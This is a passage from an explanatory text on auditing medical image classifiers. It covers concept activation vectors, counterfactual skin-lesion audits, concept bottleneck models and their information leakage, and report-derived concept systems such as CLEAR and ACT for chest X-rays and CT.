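Even two random sets of images produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) describes a later study with 20 comparison sets for each concept.

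In their medical example, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use to diagnose it. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists these as laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye, and new blood vessels with fibrous tissue. The score was low for venous beading, a non-diagnostic sign used for comparison.

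For grade 1, the classifier was also sensitive to a group of signs, including aneurysms, that is more typical of grade 2. This matched a known fault of the classifier, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the classifier to give those signs less weight at grade 1.

Laser scars, like chest drains, can be a shortcut because they result from treatment, in this case for advanced retinopathy. A high TCAV score for laser scars is consistent with the grading rules, but it is not evidence that the classifier can find untreated disease.

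Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the images. The captions were correct more often for some networks than for others. The researchers estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it without captions, and TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. But a caption is much easier to separate from a cab than one skin structure is from another, so TCAV's success in this test doesn't guarantee that it will work as well for clinical concepts.

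### An audit of five skin classifiers

Counterfactual images can reveal features that nobody thought to list. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used such images to audit five skin classifiers. These were two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier (DeepDerm), an academic classifier whose later version gained European approval (ModelDerm), and a reduced version of a competition winner (SIIM-ISIC).

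For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator takes a lesion image and a target score and produces a new version of the image. During training, it has to meet three requirements: the new image must look real to a second network trained to detect fakes, the classifier must give it the target score, and the generator must be able to turn it back into something close to the original.

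An earlier version of this technique could also change features that had no effect on the classifier. Its fake-detecting network compared each edited picture with real pictures that received a similar score, which rewarded the generator for copying anything those pictures had in common. DeGrave and colleagues removed that reward by comparing the edited pictures with all real pictures.

They then made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each lesion and discarded pairs that had visible defects or whose scores both fell on the same side of the operating threshold. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs for every classifier without knowing which version was which. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later with a list compiled from those descriptions.

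In every combination of classifier and image type, the most frequent difference was how dark the lesion was. Some of the other differences had nothing to do with the lesion:

| Feature | Usual effect on the melanoma score | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | higher, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | yes |
| More colours in the lesion | higher | yes |
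| Atypical pigment network | higher for DeepDerm and both apps | yes |
| Blue-white veil | higher, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | yes |
| Pinker surroundings | higher or lower, depending on the classifier | no |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | higher or lower, depending on the classifier | no |
| Hair on surrounding skin | lower in most dermoscopic images | no |
| More skin grooves around the lesion | lower for Scanoma and ModelDerm | no |

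In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it consistently raised the score. This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator was changing the skin tone, the lighting or both. Either change would be a reason to test the classifiers separately on patients with dark skin.

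An unexpected feature can still be useful. Brown spots can indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and hair or grooves can suggest where on the body the lesion is. Sensitivity to the camera's colour balance cannot be defended in this way.

Colour is also the only feature that the team could check with a second method. They used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images without changing anything else. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. Most of the other findings lack this confirmation because the team had no reliable way to add or remove features such as an atypical pigment network on their own.

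The audit measures how often dermatologists noticed a difference, not how strongly that difference affected the score. A subtle change in texture might affect the score greatly without dermatologists noticing it. Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor indicator of a classifier's accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most closely, but other classifiers performed better.

### Testing the audit on classifiers with known targets

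Nobody knows for certain which features those five classifiers used, so the audit can't show how often its conclusions are right. To address this problem, in November 2026 Rahman and colleagues trained control classifiers to detect one chosen skin structure and checked whether an audit could identify the structure.

Their generator has seven settings, one for each concept on the 7-point checklist. To test a classifier, they raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six fixed and recorded how much the classifier's log-odds changed. They did this from four starting points, two based on real images and two on typical profiles of benign and malignant lesions. They used their concept detector, which was trained on Derm7pt and is separate from the generator, to check what had changed in the generated images. The settings for four concepts (pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression)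 passed this check because each raised the detector's score for its own concept more than any other setting did.

The researchers wrote down their criteria for success before the first run. For each control classifier, the knob for its target had to have the largest positive effect from at least three of the four starting points, and that effect had to be significant. The negative control was a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for real melanoma classifiers.

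One of the first two control classifiers learned to separate the quarter of images with the most pigmentation from the quarter with the least, according to a network's estimates. The other did the same for blue-whitish veil. The audit identified pigmentation from all four starting points but never identified the veil, so it failed by the researchers' own rule.

The control itself was largely at fault. Veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimate of 0.5 or more, so even the "high" quarter contained almost no images with veil. The two quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network, so a network trained on these groups could separate them more easily by vessels than by veil. In the audit, the vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised the network's log-odds by 4.9, and the veil knob raised them by only 1.2. The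 veil knob was also one of the three that had failed the detector's check, so the test could not show that the audit would have recognised a classifier that did rely on veil.

Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls. They paired each image that had a high estimate for the target concept with one that had a low estimate but was similar in the other six concepts and had the same diagnosis. The groups now differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by no more than 0.16 in anything else on the list. They trained four classifiers for each of the four concepts with working knobs and compared several methods:

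| Method | Targets found | Agreement between retrained versions of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Concept activation vectors, researchers' own program | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| Concept activation vectors, Captum software library | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression of the classifier's output on concept scores of real images | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column is the average correlation between the concept results for two networks of the same design trained from different random starts.

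The gap between 16 and 11 is smaller than it looks, because the four classifiers for each concept learned from the same pairs of images and are not independent tests. Rahman and colleagues counted a concept as passed if a method found the target in at least three of its four classifiers. By that count, the counterfactual audit passed on all four concepts, and their version of concept activation vectors passed on all but pigmentation. Four of the five classifiers where concept activation vectors failed were vision transformers.

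Some of the failures come from the choice of layer. After the late layers of many networks, only averaging and one weighted sum remain, so the gradient is the same for every image. Each TCAV score is then exactly 0 or 1, as were 95.8% of the scores from Captum. An earlier layer avoids this problem, so TCAV might have found more of the targets with a better choice of layer. The comparison is therefore evidence only against particular ways of running TCAV.

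The counterfactual audit's perfect result also had a weakness, because the same network had supplied the concept estimates for training the generator and choosing the control images. If that network mistook dark hair for pigment network, changing "pigment network" in the generator could alter hair, and the control classifier could rely on hair too. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from the separate concept detector. The audit found the target in all 12 controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation, but there were too few matched pairs to test the concept of regression. Both networks were trained on Derm7pt, so they could still share some errors.

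Concept activation vectors passed the faulty veil control that the counterfactual audit failed. The researchers had chosen the example images for the veil vector using the same estimates they used to build the control, so both contained the same mixture of veil and vessels. An audit method can therefore look accurate because its examples and its test share a mistake.

### What a p-value means in an audit

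The single shuffled-label classifier met the rule set in advance, with effects only 2% as large as those of the melanoma classifiers. But its output hardly varied, whatever the image. When Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its outputs on real images, the shuffled-label classifier's effects were 47% as large as those of the melanoma classifiers, well above the 25% limit.

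They trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels. None of the 18 could have learned what melanoma looks like, yet 13% of the tests on them showed a positive, statistically significant effect. If the knobs had no effect on these classifiers, the figure should have been at most about 2.5%. Under the rule for control classifiers, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

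A small p-value here is evidence that the classifier responds to a knob, but it doesn't show that the response is large. Suppose turning a knob raises a shuffled-label classifier's log-odds of melanoma by an average of 0.02 across 64 generated images, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average is 0.02/(0.05/√64) = 3.2 standard errors above zero, so p is about 0.002. That is strong evidence that this classifier responds to the knob, but its predicted odds of melanoma have risen by only 2%. Generating 640 images instead would make the p-value far smaller, but the effect would be the same size.

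Almost any network will respond a little to a visible change in an image, whatever labels it was trained on. The classifiers trained on shuffled labels started from weights learned on everyday photographs, so they could probably already detect colour and texture. The hypothesis of exactly zero response is therefore easy to reject, and rejecting it gives little evidence of what a classifier learned from the diagnoses it was trained on. TCAV's t-test has the same weakness, because with 500 repetitions and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 would differ significantly from 0.5.

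A more useful comparison is with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. For the six melanoma classifiers in the main analysis, the pigmentation knob had an average effect of 1.01 times the spread of their outputs. For the 18 shuffled-label classifiers, the average was 0.23 and the 95th percentile was 0.88. The melanoma classifiers therefore responded to pigmentation much more than the shuffled-label classifiers did on average, but not by a wide margin over the most responsive of them. Pigmentation's rank as the strongest of the four knobs is weak evidence, because it also ranked first for 11 of the 18 shuffled-label classifiers.

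This comparison also gives a p-value, but the number of shuffled-label classifiers limits how small it can be. With 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(18 + 1) = 0.053, reached when the real classifier's effect exceeds all of theirs. A p-value of 0.01 would require at least 99 shuffled-label classifiers.

Rahman and colleagues also calculated how far the target's effect exceeded that of the next strongest knob, again relative to the spread of outputs. This margin separated the matched controls from every shuffled-label classifier for pigment network and vessels, and in seven of eight cases for pigmentation. For regression, the margin was close to zero, so the audit's four passes there are less trustworthy. They devised this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

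The finding about pigmentation has better support. The pigmentation knob raised the log-odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of skin images, by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the odds by about 23. It also raised the log-odds in all six classifiers trained on another collection. The effect of the regression knob did not replicate in the second collection.

### When one edit changes several concepts

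Every method that relies on existing images has difficulty separating concepts that occur together. If most photographs with hard exudates also show haemorrhages, a concept activation vector for exudates will point partly towards haemorrhages, so a high TCAV score could come from either. Kim and colleagues propose a relative vector, which separates images of one concept from images of related concepts instead of random images. Matching the images on other concepts, as Rahman and colleagues did for their controls, would also help.

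The regression method has the same weakness, even though it found all 16 targets. The test did not expose this weakness because matching had largely removed the correlations between concepts in the controls' training data. The melanoma classifiers were trained on ordinary data, in which concepts occur together, and the methods disagreed about them. Blood vessels had the largest coefficient in the regression, but turning the vessel knob had almost no effect on average.

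Editing images should settle such a disagreement, but only if the edit changes one concept. The pigmentation knob raised the detector's score for blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and its score for pigmentation by only 3.2. The vessel knob made the pigment network fainter. Rahman and colleagues used another regression to divide each knob's effect among the changes the detector measured. The change in vessels itself raised the melanoma log-odds by 0.40 to 1.25 in the six classifiers, but other changes caused by the same knob lowered them by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers apparently did respond to vessels, but the knob's side effects had hidden part of the response.

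For pigmentation, veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect in the same analysis. In the 31 series of images where pigmentation changed more than any other concept, the score still rose in all six classifiers. However, the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses. The concept detector may miss much of what the knobs changed in the images.

Editing chest X-rays has similar side effects. Two radiologists reviewed 800 images edited with *RoentMod* and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight findings, the program added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. But 92% of the images with added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) also showed an enlarged heart, as did 35% to 50% of the images with other findings added, although no one had requested it. If a classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds edema, the classifier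 may therefore be correct. A fair test has to compare the change in score with what radiologists see in the edited image. The RoentMod team did this for a classifier they had retrained on such images. That classifier relied less on unrelated findings but tended to miss one finding when another was present, because each edit in its training had added only one.

A classifier may also respond to flaws in unrealistic generated images. In Rahman and colleagues' first attempts, about 80% of the generated lesions had an average colour outside the range of 99% of real images. They traced this to the random noise the generator starts from, and adjusting the noise to match the colours of real lesions cut the share to 7–13%. This correction mattered because changing only the colour moved the melanoma log-odds by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, as much as some of the concept knobs did. The images were also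 small, and no dermatologist checked whether the pigment networks in them looked atypical or just more visible.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that with any generator it can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about how such images look. It proposes making counterfactuals without a generator, by searching for an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it is not the most realistic one. This removes the generator's influence, but a less realistic image makes it harder for a clinician to say which finding has changed. Adding real ink to the skin around a mole, or shifting the colour of a photograph by a formula, avoids both problems, but no comparable edit exists yet for most of the structures that dermatologists look for.

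## Describing images in named concepts

Concept activation vectors and counterfactual images help researchers find out what a trained classifier depends on. Researchers can also build a classifier that first describes the image in clinical concepts, such as "bone spur: 0.9", and then computes the diagnosis from that description. A doctor can compare the description with the image, which makes many errors easier to find. But a score labelled "bone spur" may also measure something else.

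### The concept bottleneck model

Researchers tried this design in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook it in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that using modern networks in the design could largely close that accuracy gap. In their model, a concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the diagnosis, but the finished model needs only the image.

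Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. The two parts come together only when the model is in use.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint: both parts learn at once, by minimizing the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error.

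The setting λ determines how closely the scores must match the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer can contain anything that helps predict the diagnosis.

Their medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Model | Error in grade | Error in concepts |
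|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The errors are root mean squares, so a model was typically off by less than half a grade. Passing through the concepts did not reduce accuracy here. The researchers obtained concept scores from the ordinary network by fitting linear functions to its internal values after training, but those scores were less accurate than the scores from any bottleneck model. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

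The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the knee X-rays to match the ordinary network. To explain such savings, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which both parts are linear. With a very large training set,

(excess error of the independent bottleneck) / (excess error of the ordinary model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the diagnosis and concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and diagnosis labels ten times as noisy as the concept labels, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10. If the concept labels are ten times as noisy instead, the limit rises to 0.91. A bottleneck may therefore save few training images when specialists disagree about the concepts more than about the diagnosis, as the four dermatologists did for basal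 cell carcinoma.

### Correcting a concept and tracing an error

A user who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it and see how the diagnosis changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the radiologists' labels. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, because the part of it that predicts the grade had been trained on true concept labels.

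Replacing the concept scores with their true values slightly increased the error of one joint model. It was trained with λ = 0.01, which let its scores drift away from the concepts they were named after, and its label predictor had adapted to the distorted scores. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer, even though accuracy before correction was about the same, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Developers therefore have to test directly whether corrections work, because accuracy on the diagnosis and the concepts doesn't guarantee it.

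The knee grade is also a favourable case because radiologists use these concepts to assign it, so the true concepts provide much of the answer. A biopsy result doesn't follow from the visible findings in this way.

An invented model for moles shows how a bottleneck helps to locate an error. It computes the log-odds of melanoma as

−3 + 2.5 × (atypical network) + 2.5 × (blue-whitish veil) + 1 × (streaks).

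For a mole that turns out to be a melanoma, the concept scores are 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which give log-odds of −1.85, or a 14% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist sees a clearly atypical network in the image. Changing that score to 1 raises the log-odds to 0.4 and the probability to 60%, so the error was in a concept score. A different melanoma shows only a veil, and the model scores all three concepts correctly but gives a probability of 38%. Either the rule gives the veil too little weight, or the list lacks a sign that this melanoma showed. An ordinary neural network would output 14% or 38% without indicating which part to repair.

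The rule that predicts the diagnosis from the concepts can matter as much as the concepts themselves. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, built an independent bottleneck model called XpertXAI for chest X-rays. A radiologist needed about 20 minutes to list the concepts, and a program then labelled 35,893 X-rays by searching their reports for matching phrases, ignoring negated ones. The F1 score for the diagnosis was 0.866 with a decision tree as the label predictor, but 0.688 with a small neural network, which was below the 0.740 of an ordinary network.

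That last comparison is shaky, because the ordinary network's reported F1 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), which can't happen if all three are averages of the same kind. XpertXAI's concept F1 of 0.842 also counts a concept as found if it had one of the model's two highest scores. One radiologist rated the explanations for 60 X-rays, most of them as fully relevant.

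In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) automated the search for errors. They added a bottleneck to a finished classifier without retraining its image network. When the diagnosis is wrong, their program sets the most influential concept scores to 0 or 1, trying small combinations first, until the diagnosis becomes correct. The edited scores then serve as extra training examples for the label predictor.

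The gains were small. On 644 ovarian ultrasound images unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about eight more images classified correctly, and the AUC stayed at 0.839. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59% and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.84.

The search selects edits that change the diagnosis without checking whether they match the image. For the invented melanoma with only a veil, it could reach the right answer by setting "atypical network" to 1, although the mole has none. That edit would suggest a misread concept when the cause was a bad rule or an incomplete list of concepts. Thapa and colleagues had clinical experts review the edits for ultrasound, and any team using this method would need to do the same.

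### Explanations that don't produce the diagnosis

A bottleneck can lower accuracy when the concepts miss part of what the image shows. When Harmanani and colleagues added one to a strong image network, the AUC for breast cancer fell from 0.935 to 0.918 on ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms. For bird species, accuracy fell from 86% to 67%.

The same paper's system, MedCBR, avoids this loss by predicting the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from the same image features. It reached AUCs of 0.942 and 0.840. A language model then uses the diagnosis, the concept scores and the text of a guideline to write an explanation. But the network doesn't use the concept scores to compute the diagnosis, so correcting a score doesn't change the diagnosis. The explanation describes how a radiologist might justify the diagnosis, but not how the network reached it.

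A model can explain a diagnosis well and still get it wrong. Harmanani and colleagues had a radiologist score how well models interpreted the concepts, combined them and applied the guideline in written explanations for 20 cases. On ultrasound, MedGemma, a general medical model, scored 99% to 100% for its explanations, but its sensitivity for cancer was only 35%. MedCBR scored 86% for assigning the right guideline category, and its sensitivity was 82.5%.

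### How concept scores leak other information

Even when the diagnosis does pass through the concept scores, those scores can carry more than the concepts. Researchers call this leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the problem using the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. Here is an invented model with a single concept and 100 patients:

| Patients | Bone spur | Arthritis | Score for "bone spur" |
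|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | severe | 0.95 |
| 20 | yes | mild | 0.65 |
| 20 | no | severe | 0.35 |
| 30 | no | mild | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score detects every bone spur and raises no false alarms. Someone who knew only whether each patient had a spur could guess the severity correctly for at most 60 patients, but a label predictor can learn what the four values stand for and get all 100 right. The extra information comes from something else in the image, such as the width of the joint space or the hospital's marker, and a doctor who sees "bone spur: 0.65" can't tell what that is. If the doctor confirms the spur by changing 0.65 to 1, the diagnosis may wrongly switch from mild to severe.

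*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is its predicted score, Y is the diagnosis and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true concept provides 0.03 bits of information about severity, while the score provides 1 bit, which is all there is. Scores can also leak information about each other, for instance when the score for bone spurs depends partly on the joint space.

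A model can have high concept accuracy and still leak, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper proposes training one linear classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concept scores. If the scores give a higher F1, they are leaking. In the invented example, F1 for severe arthritis would be 0.60 with the true concept and 0.83 with the score. This test can underestimate leakage because a linear classifier has only one cut-off and can't use all four values.

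*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or its category, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. On everyday photographs, a "hard" bottleneck model, which passes on only yes or no for each concept, fell to about chance. A label-free model takes its concept scores from a system trained on images and text instead of from human labels. It remained almost as accurate as before, which means its "concepts" hardly restricted the information it could use.

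A low leakage figure can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores leaked little because the diagnosis didn't depend on them. These figures come from a single training run, but the reason for the low score would apply to any model of that design.

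Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 stops the leak in the invented example, but also reduces accuracy from 100% to 60%. Independent training also helps, because the label predictor is not trained on the model's scores. A decision tree trained on zeros and ones, like the one in XpertXAI, usually sets its cut-off at 0.5, so it treats all scores on the same side of 0.5 alike. Developers who lose accuracy this way can look for the missing information and add it to the list as a concept, unless it turns out to be a hospital marker, in which case the lost accuracy is not worth recovering.

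Koh and colleagues also considered connecting the image directly to the diagnosis, to make up for an incomplete list of concepts. A user can then no longer be sure that correcting a concept fully corrects its effect on the diagnosis, because the direct connection may carry information about the same concept.

None of these remedies ensures that the model recognises a concept from the right evidence. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut can raise concept accuracy too, if the test images also contain it.

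The bottleneck models did give some protection against shortcuts. The researchers trained models on images in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong for 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model for 48%. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so each attribute had appeared on many backgrounds in training. The protection may be weaker for hospital images, because many signs of disease can be linked to a single scanner if it is used for the sickest patients.

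### Concepts from captions and reports

A standard bottleneck model needs an expert to choose and label every concept in advance. Hospitals already have millions of images with written reports, which researchers can use to produce concept scores without those labels. They train an image network and a text network together, so that each image and its report get similar vectors (lists of numbers) and mismatched pairs get different ones. The similarity between an image and any phrase is then the dot product of their vectors, after scaling both to length 1.

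For example, if an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If "no pleural effusion" has the vector (1, 0), its similarity to the image is 0.60. A common formula combines the two similarities into a single score, e^0.96/(e^0.96 + e^0.60) = 0.59. Such scores can rank images, but they aren't probabilities of an effusion. In real systems of this kind, they typically lie between 0.45 and 0.53 whatever the image shows, so they are badly calibrated.

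MONET, a dermatology system from 2024, was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text. According to Wu and colleagues, it showed that automatically obtained concepts can help audit both datasets and classifiers. Its auditing method clusters images, as in the search for hidden subgroups, then lists the concepts that are unusually common in the clusters with the most errors. A radiologist no longer has to spot the pattern by eye, as long as the list includes a phrase that describes it.

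*An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model* (2025) describes ConceptCLIP, which covers many kinds of medical image. Each of its 23 million training examples combines an image and its caption with standard terms from a medical vocabulary, so that "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" can count as the same concept.

In *CLEAR*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 873,342 chest X-rays with reports. A language model split the reports from one hospital into 368,294 different short observations, such as "tiny left pleural effusion". CLEAR computes the similarity between an X-ray and each observation. Another language model converts the observations into vectors, and CLEAR represents the X-ray as the sum of these vectors, weighted by the similarities.

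Three radiologists checked 50 extracted observations against the original reports and found none that the language model had invented. With 50 examples, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of invented observations extends to 7%, which would be about 26,000 of the phrases.

Han and colleagues also used CLEAR to find a fault in one of their own classifiers, a linear one trained to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum, which is a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. Its AUC was 0.727, and its most influential phrases were mostly about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The two findings often occurred together in the training labels. When the researchers kept only the 49,167 phrases about the central chest and retrained the classifier, its AUC rose to 0.784.

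This repair was only partial. CheXzero, an earlier system, had an AUC of 0.896 for the same finding before training on those labels and 0.728 afterwards. Han and colleagues describe the correction as impossible with an ordinary network. But leaving out the misleading labels gave a better result than the correction and requires no list of concepts.

### A CT audit of 221 diagnoses

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues extended this approach to CT scans with ACT (auditable CT phenotyping). They trained it on scans and reports from 38,317 patients and extracted 376,194 observations from the reports. Like CLEAR, ACT represents a scan as the sum of the observations' text vectors, weighted by how similar each observation is to the scan.

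They then trained linear classifiers on this representation to predict 221 diagnoses in patients' health records. The test set contained 2,612 CT scans of the lung arteries from 2,223 patients. ACT's image training had not included this type of scan. The average AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, an earlier system.

For the audit, Wu and colleagues measured how closely each classifier's weights aligned with each observation. A linear classifier multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers in the representation by a weight, so its weights form a vector w. The alignment is the dot product w · u, where u is the direction of the observation's text vector, measured from the average of all observations. They averaged the alignment over 20 training runs and used it to rank all 376,194 observations for each diagnosis.

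Some unrelated diagnoses had the same top-ranked observation, which suggests that not every classifier relied on signs specific to its disease. Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. One phrase about calcified plaque in the aorta and the coronary arteries ranked first for 20 of them, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection, chronic pain and major depression. The lists for osteoporosis and depression shared 14 of their top 25 observations. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15 diagnoses, including urinary retention and dependence on a ventilator or oxygen.

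Wu and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Calcified arteries are more common in older people and those with vascular disease, so some classifiers may be predicting age or general ill health. Signs of acute lung disease may indicate how sick a patient is. Drains and stents, which topped the lists for cancer that had spread and for failure to thrive, are signs of earlier treatment.

Classifiers with a high AUC could still fail the audit. Of the 71 diagnoses with an average AUC of at least 0.75, 26 had lists in which most of the top 25 observations were about calcified or narrowed arteries. Some classifiers passed, including those for pneumonia, two other lung conditions and coronary artery disease, where all of the top ten observations were direct or related evidence.

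Wu and colleagues then restricted the classifiers to acceptable evidence. Clinicians wrote rules for which observations could count towards each diagnosis, excluding drains, stents and other devices. Fifty-four diagnoses had at least one observation of evidence that defines the disease, and another 32 had only observations of associated findings. The remaining 135 had no matching observation, so a classifier that predicts them from CT probably relies on indirect signs.

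For the 86 diagnoses with acceptable evidence, the researchers rebuilt the representation using only the permitted observations and retrained the classifiers. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the unrestricted versions. AUC rose for 55 diagnoses and fell for 31. For pneumococcal pneumonia, it rose from 0.744 to 0.794. Half of the restricted lists contained no more than 1,744 observations, less than 0.5% of the total.

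This suggests that the questionable observations weren't needed for accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers stopped using the information behind them. ACT's image network describes each scan with 768 numbers, and every similarity score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Enough scores about one topic can therefore be used to calculate scores about others. Suppose each scan had only two numbers, and the phrases "left effusion", "right effusion" and "calcified arteries" had the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A scan with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would have similarities of 0.6 and 0.96 to the two effusion phrases. Anyone who knows the phrases' vectors could use those two scores to calculate the scan's similarity to "calcified arteries" as (0.96 − 0.8 × 0.6)/0.6 = 0.8.

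The same calculation is possible in ACT with more than 768 sufficiently different phrases. Scores named after effusions could then leak information about arteries to a restricted classifier. In practice, phrases on one topic have similar vectors, so the rest of the information is harder to recover. Researchers could measure the leak by trying to predict arterial calcification from the restricted representation.

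The result for hypovolemia, or low blood volume, is stronger evidence. The AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.730 even though the restricted list had only 56 observations, too few to recover all 768 numbers.

The audit also describes each classifier as a whole rather than its decision about any one patient. It leaves out how similar a particular scan is to each observation. Wu and colleagues say their study doesn't show that a misleading feature was used or removed in any individual patient. They would need matched patients or edited scans to show that the depression classifier relies on calcified arteries.

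### Testing the concept scores themselves

A concept score is also the output of a classifier, and researchers usually validate it by its AUC. If a good AUC for a diagnosis can hide shortcuts and failing subgroups, so can a good AUC for the concept "pleural effusion". An audit built on such scores would be circular, because it would rely on AUC to validate the tool meant to reveal what AUC misses.

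The AUCs are often modest, too. ACT was not trained on labels for individual findings, and its average AUC for them ranged from 0.675 to 0.749 across four groups of patients. Han and colleagues report an AUC of 0.966 for pleural effusion on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. In a collection from Indiana, they report only 0.586 for lung nodules and 0.466, no better than chance, for abnormally dark areas.

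These tests cover only a few dozen findings, while the systems use hundreds of thousands of phrases. Programs also extracted many of the reference labels from radiology reports, the same kind of text the systems learned from. A finding that radiologists tend to leave out of their reports could be missing from both the labels and the training text.

Some of the phrases describe things that a single image can't show. Han and colleagues list dozens of phrases they selected for a bottleneck model built with CLEAR, and more than half describe change over time. One is "Bilateral pleural effusion has worsened", but its score can't measure worsening because CLEAR scores each X-ray on its own. A high score for another, "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place", could come from the collapsed lung or from the drain, so this named concept includes the old shortcut of detecting the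 drain instead of the collapsed lung.

A referee for CLEAR raised a similar objection in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), writing that the scores reflect "statistical similarity in an embedding space" and that the system doesn't verify whether the findings are really there. Han and colleagues agreed and withdrew their claim that every prediction was "traceable" to specific observations.

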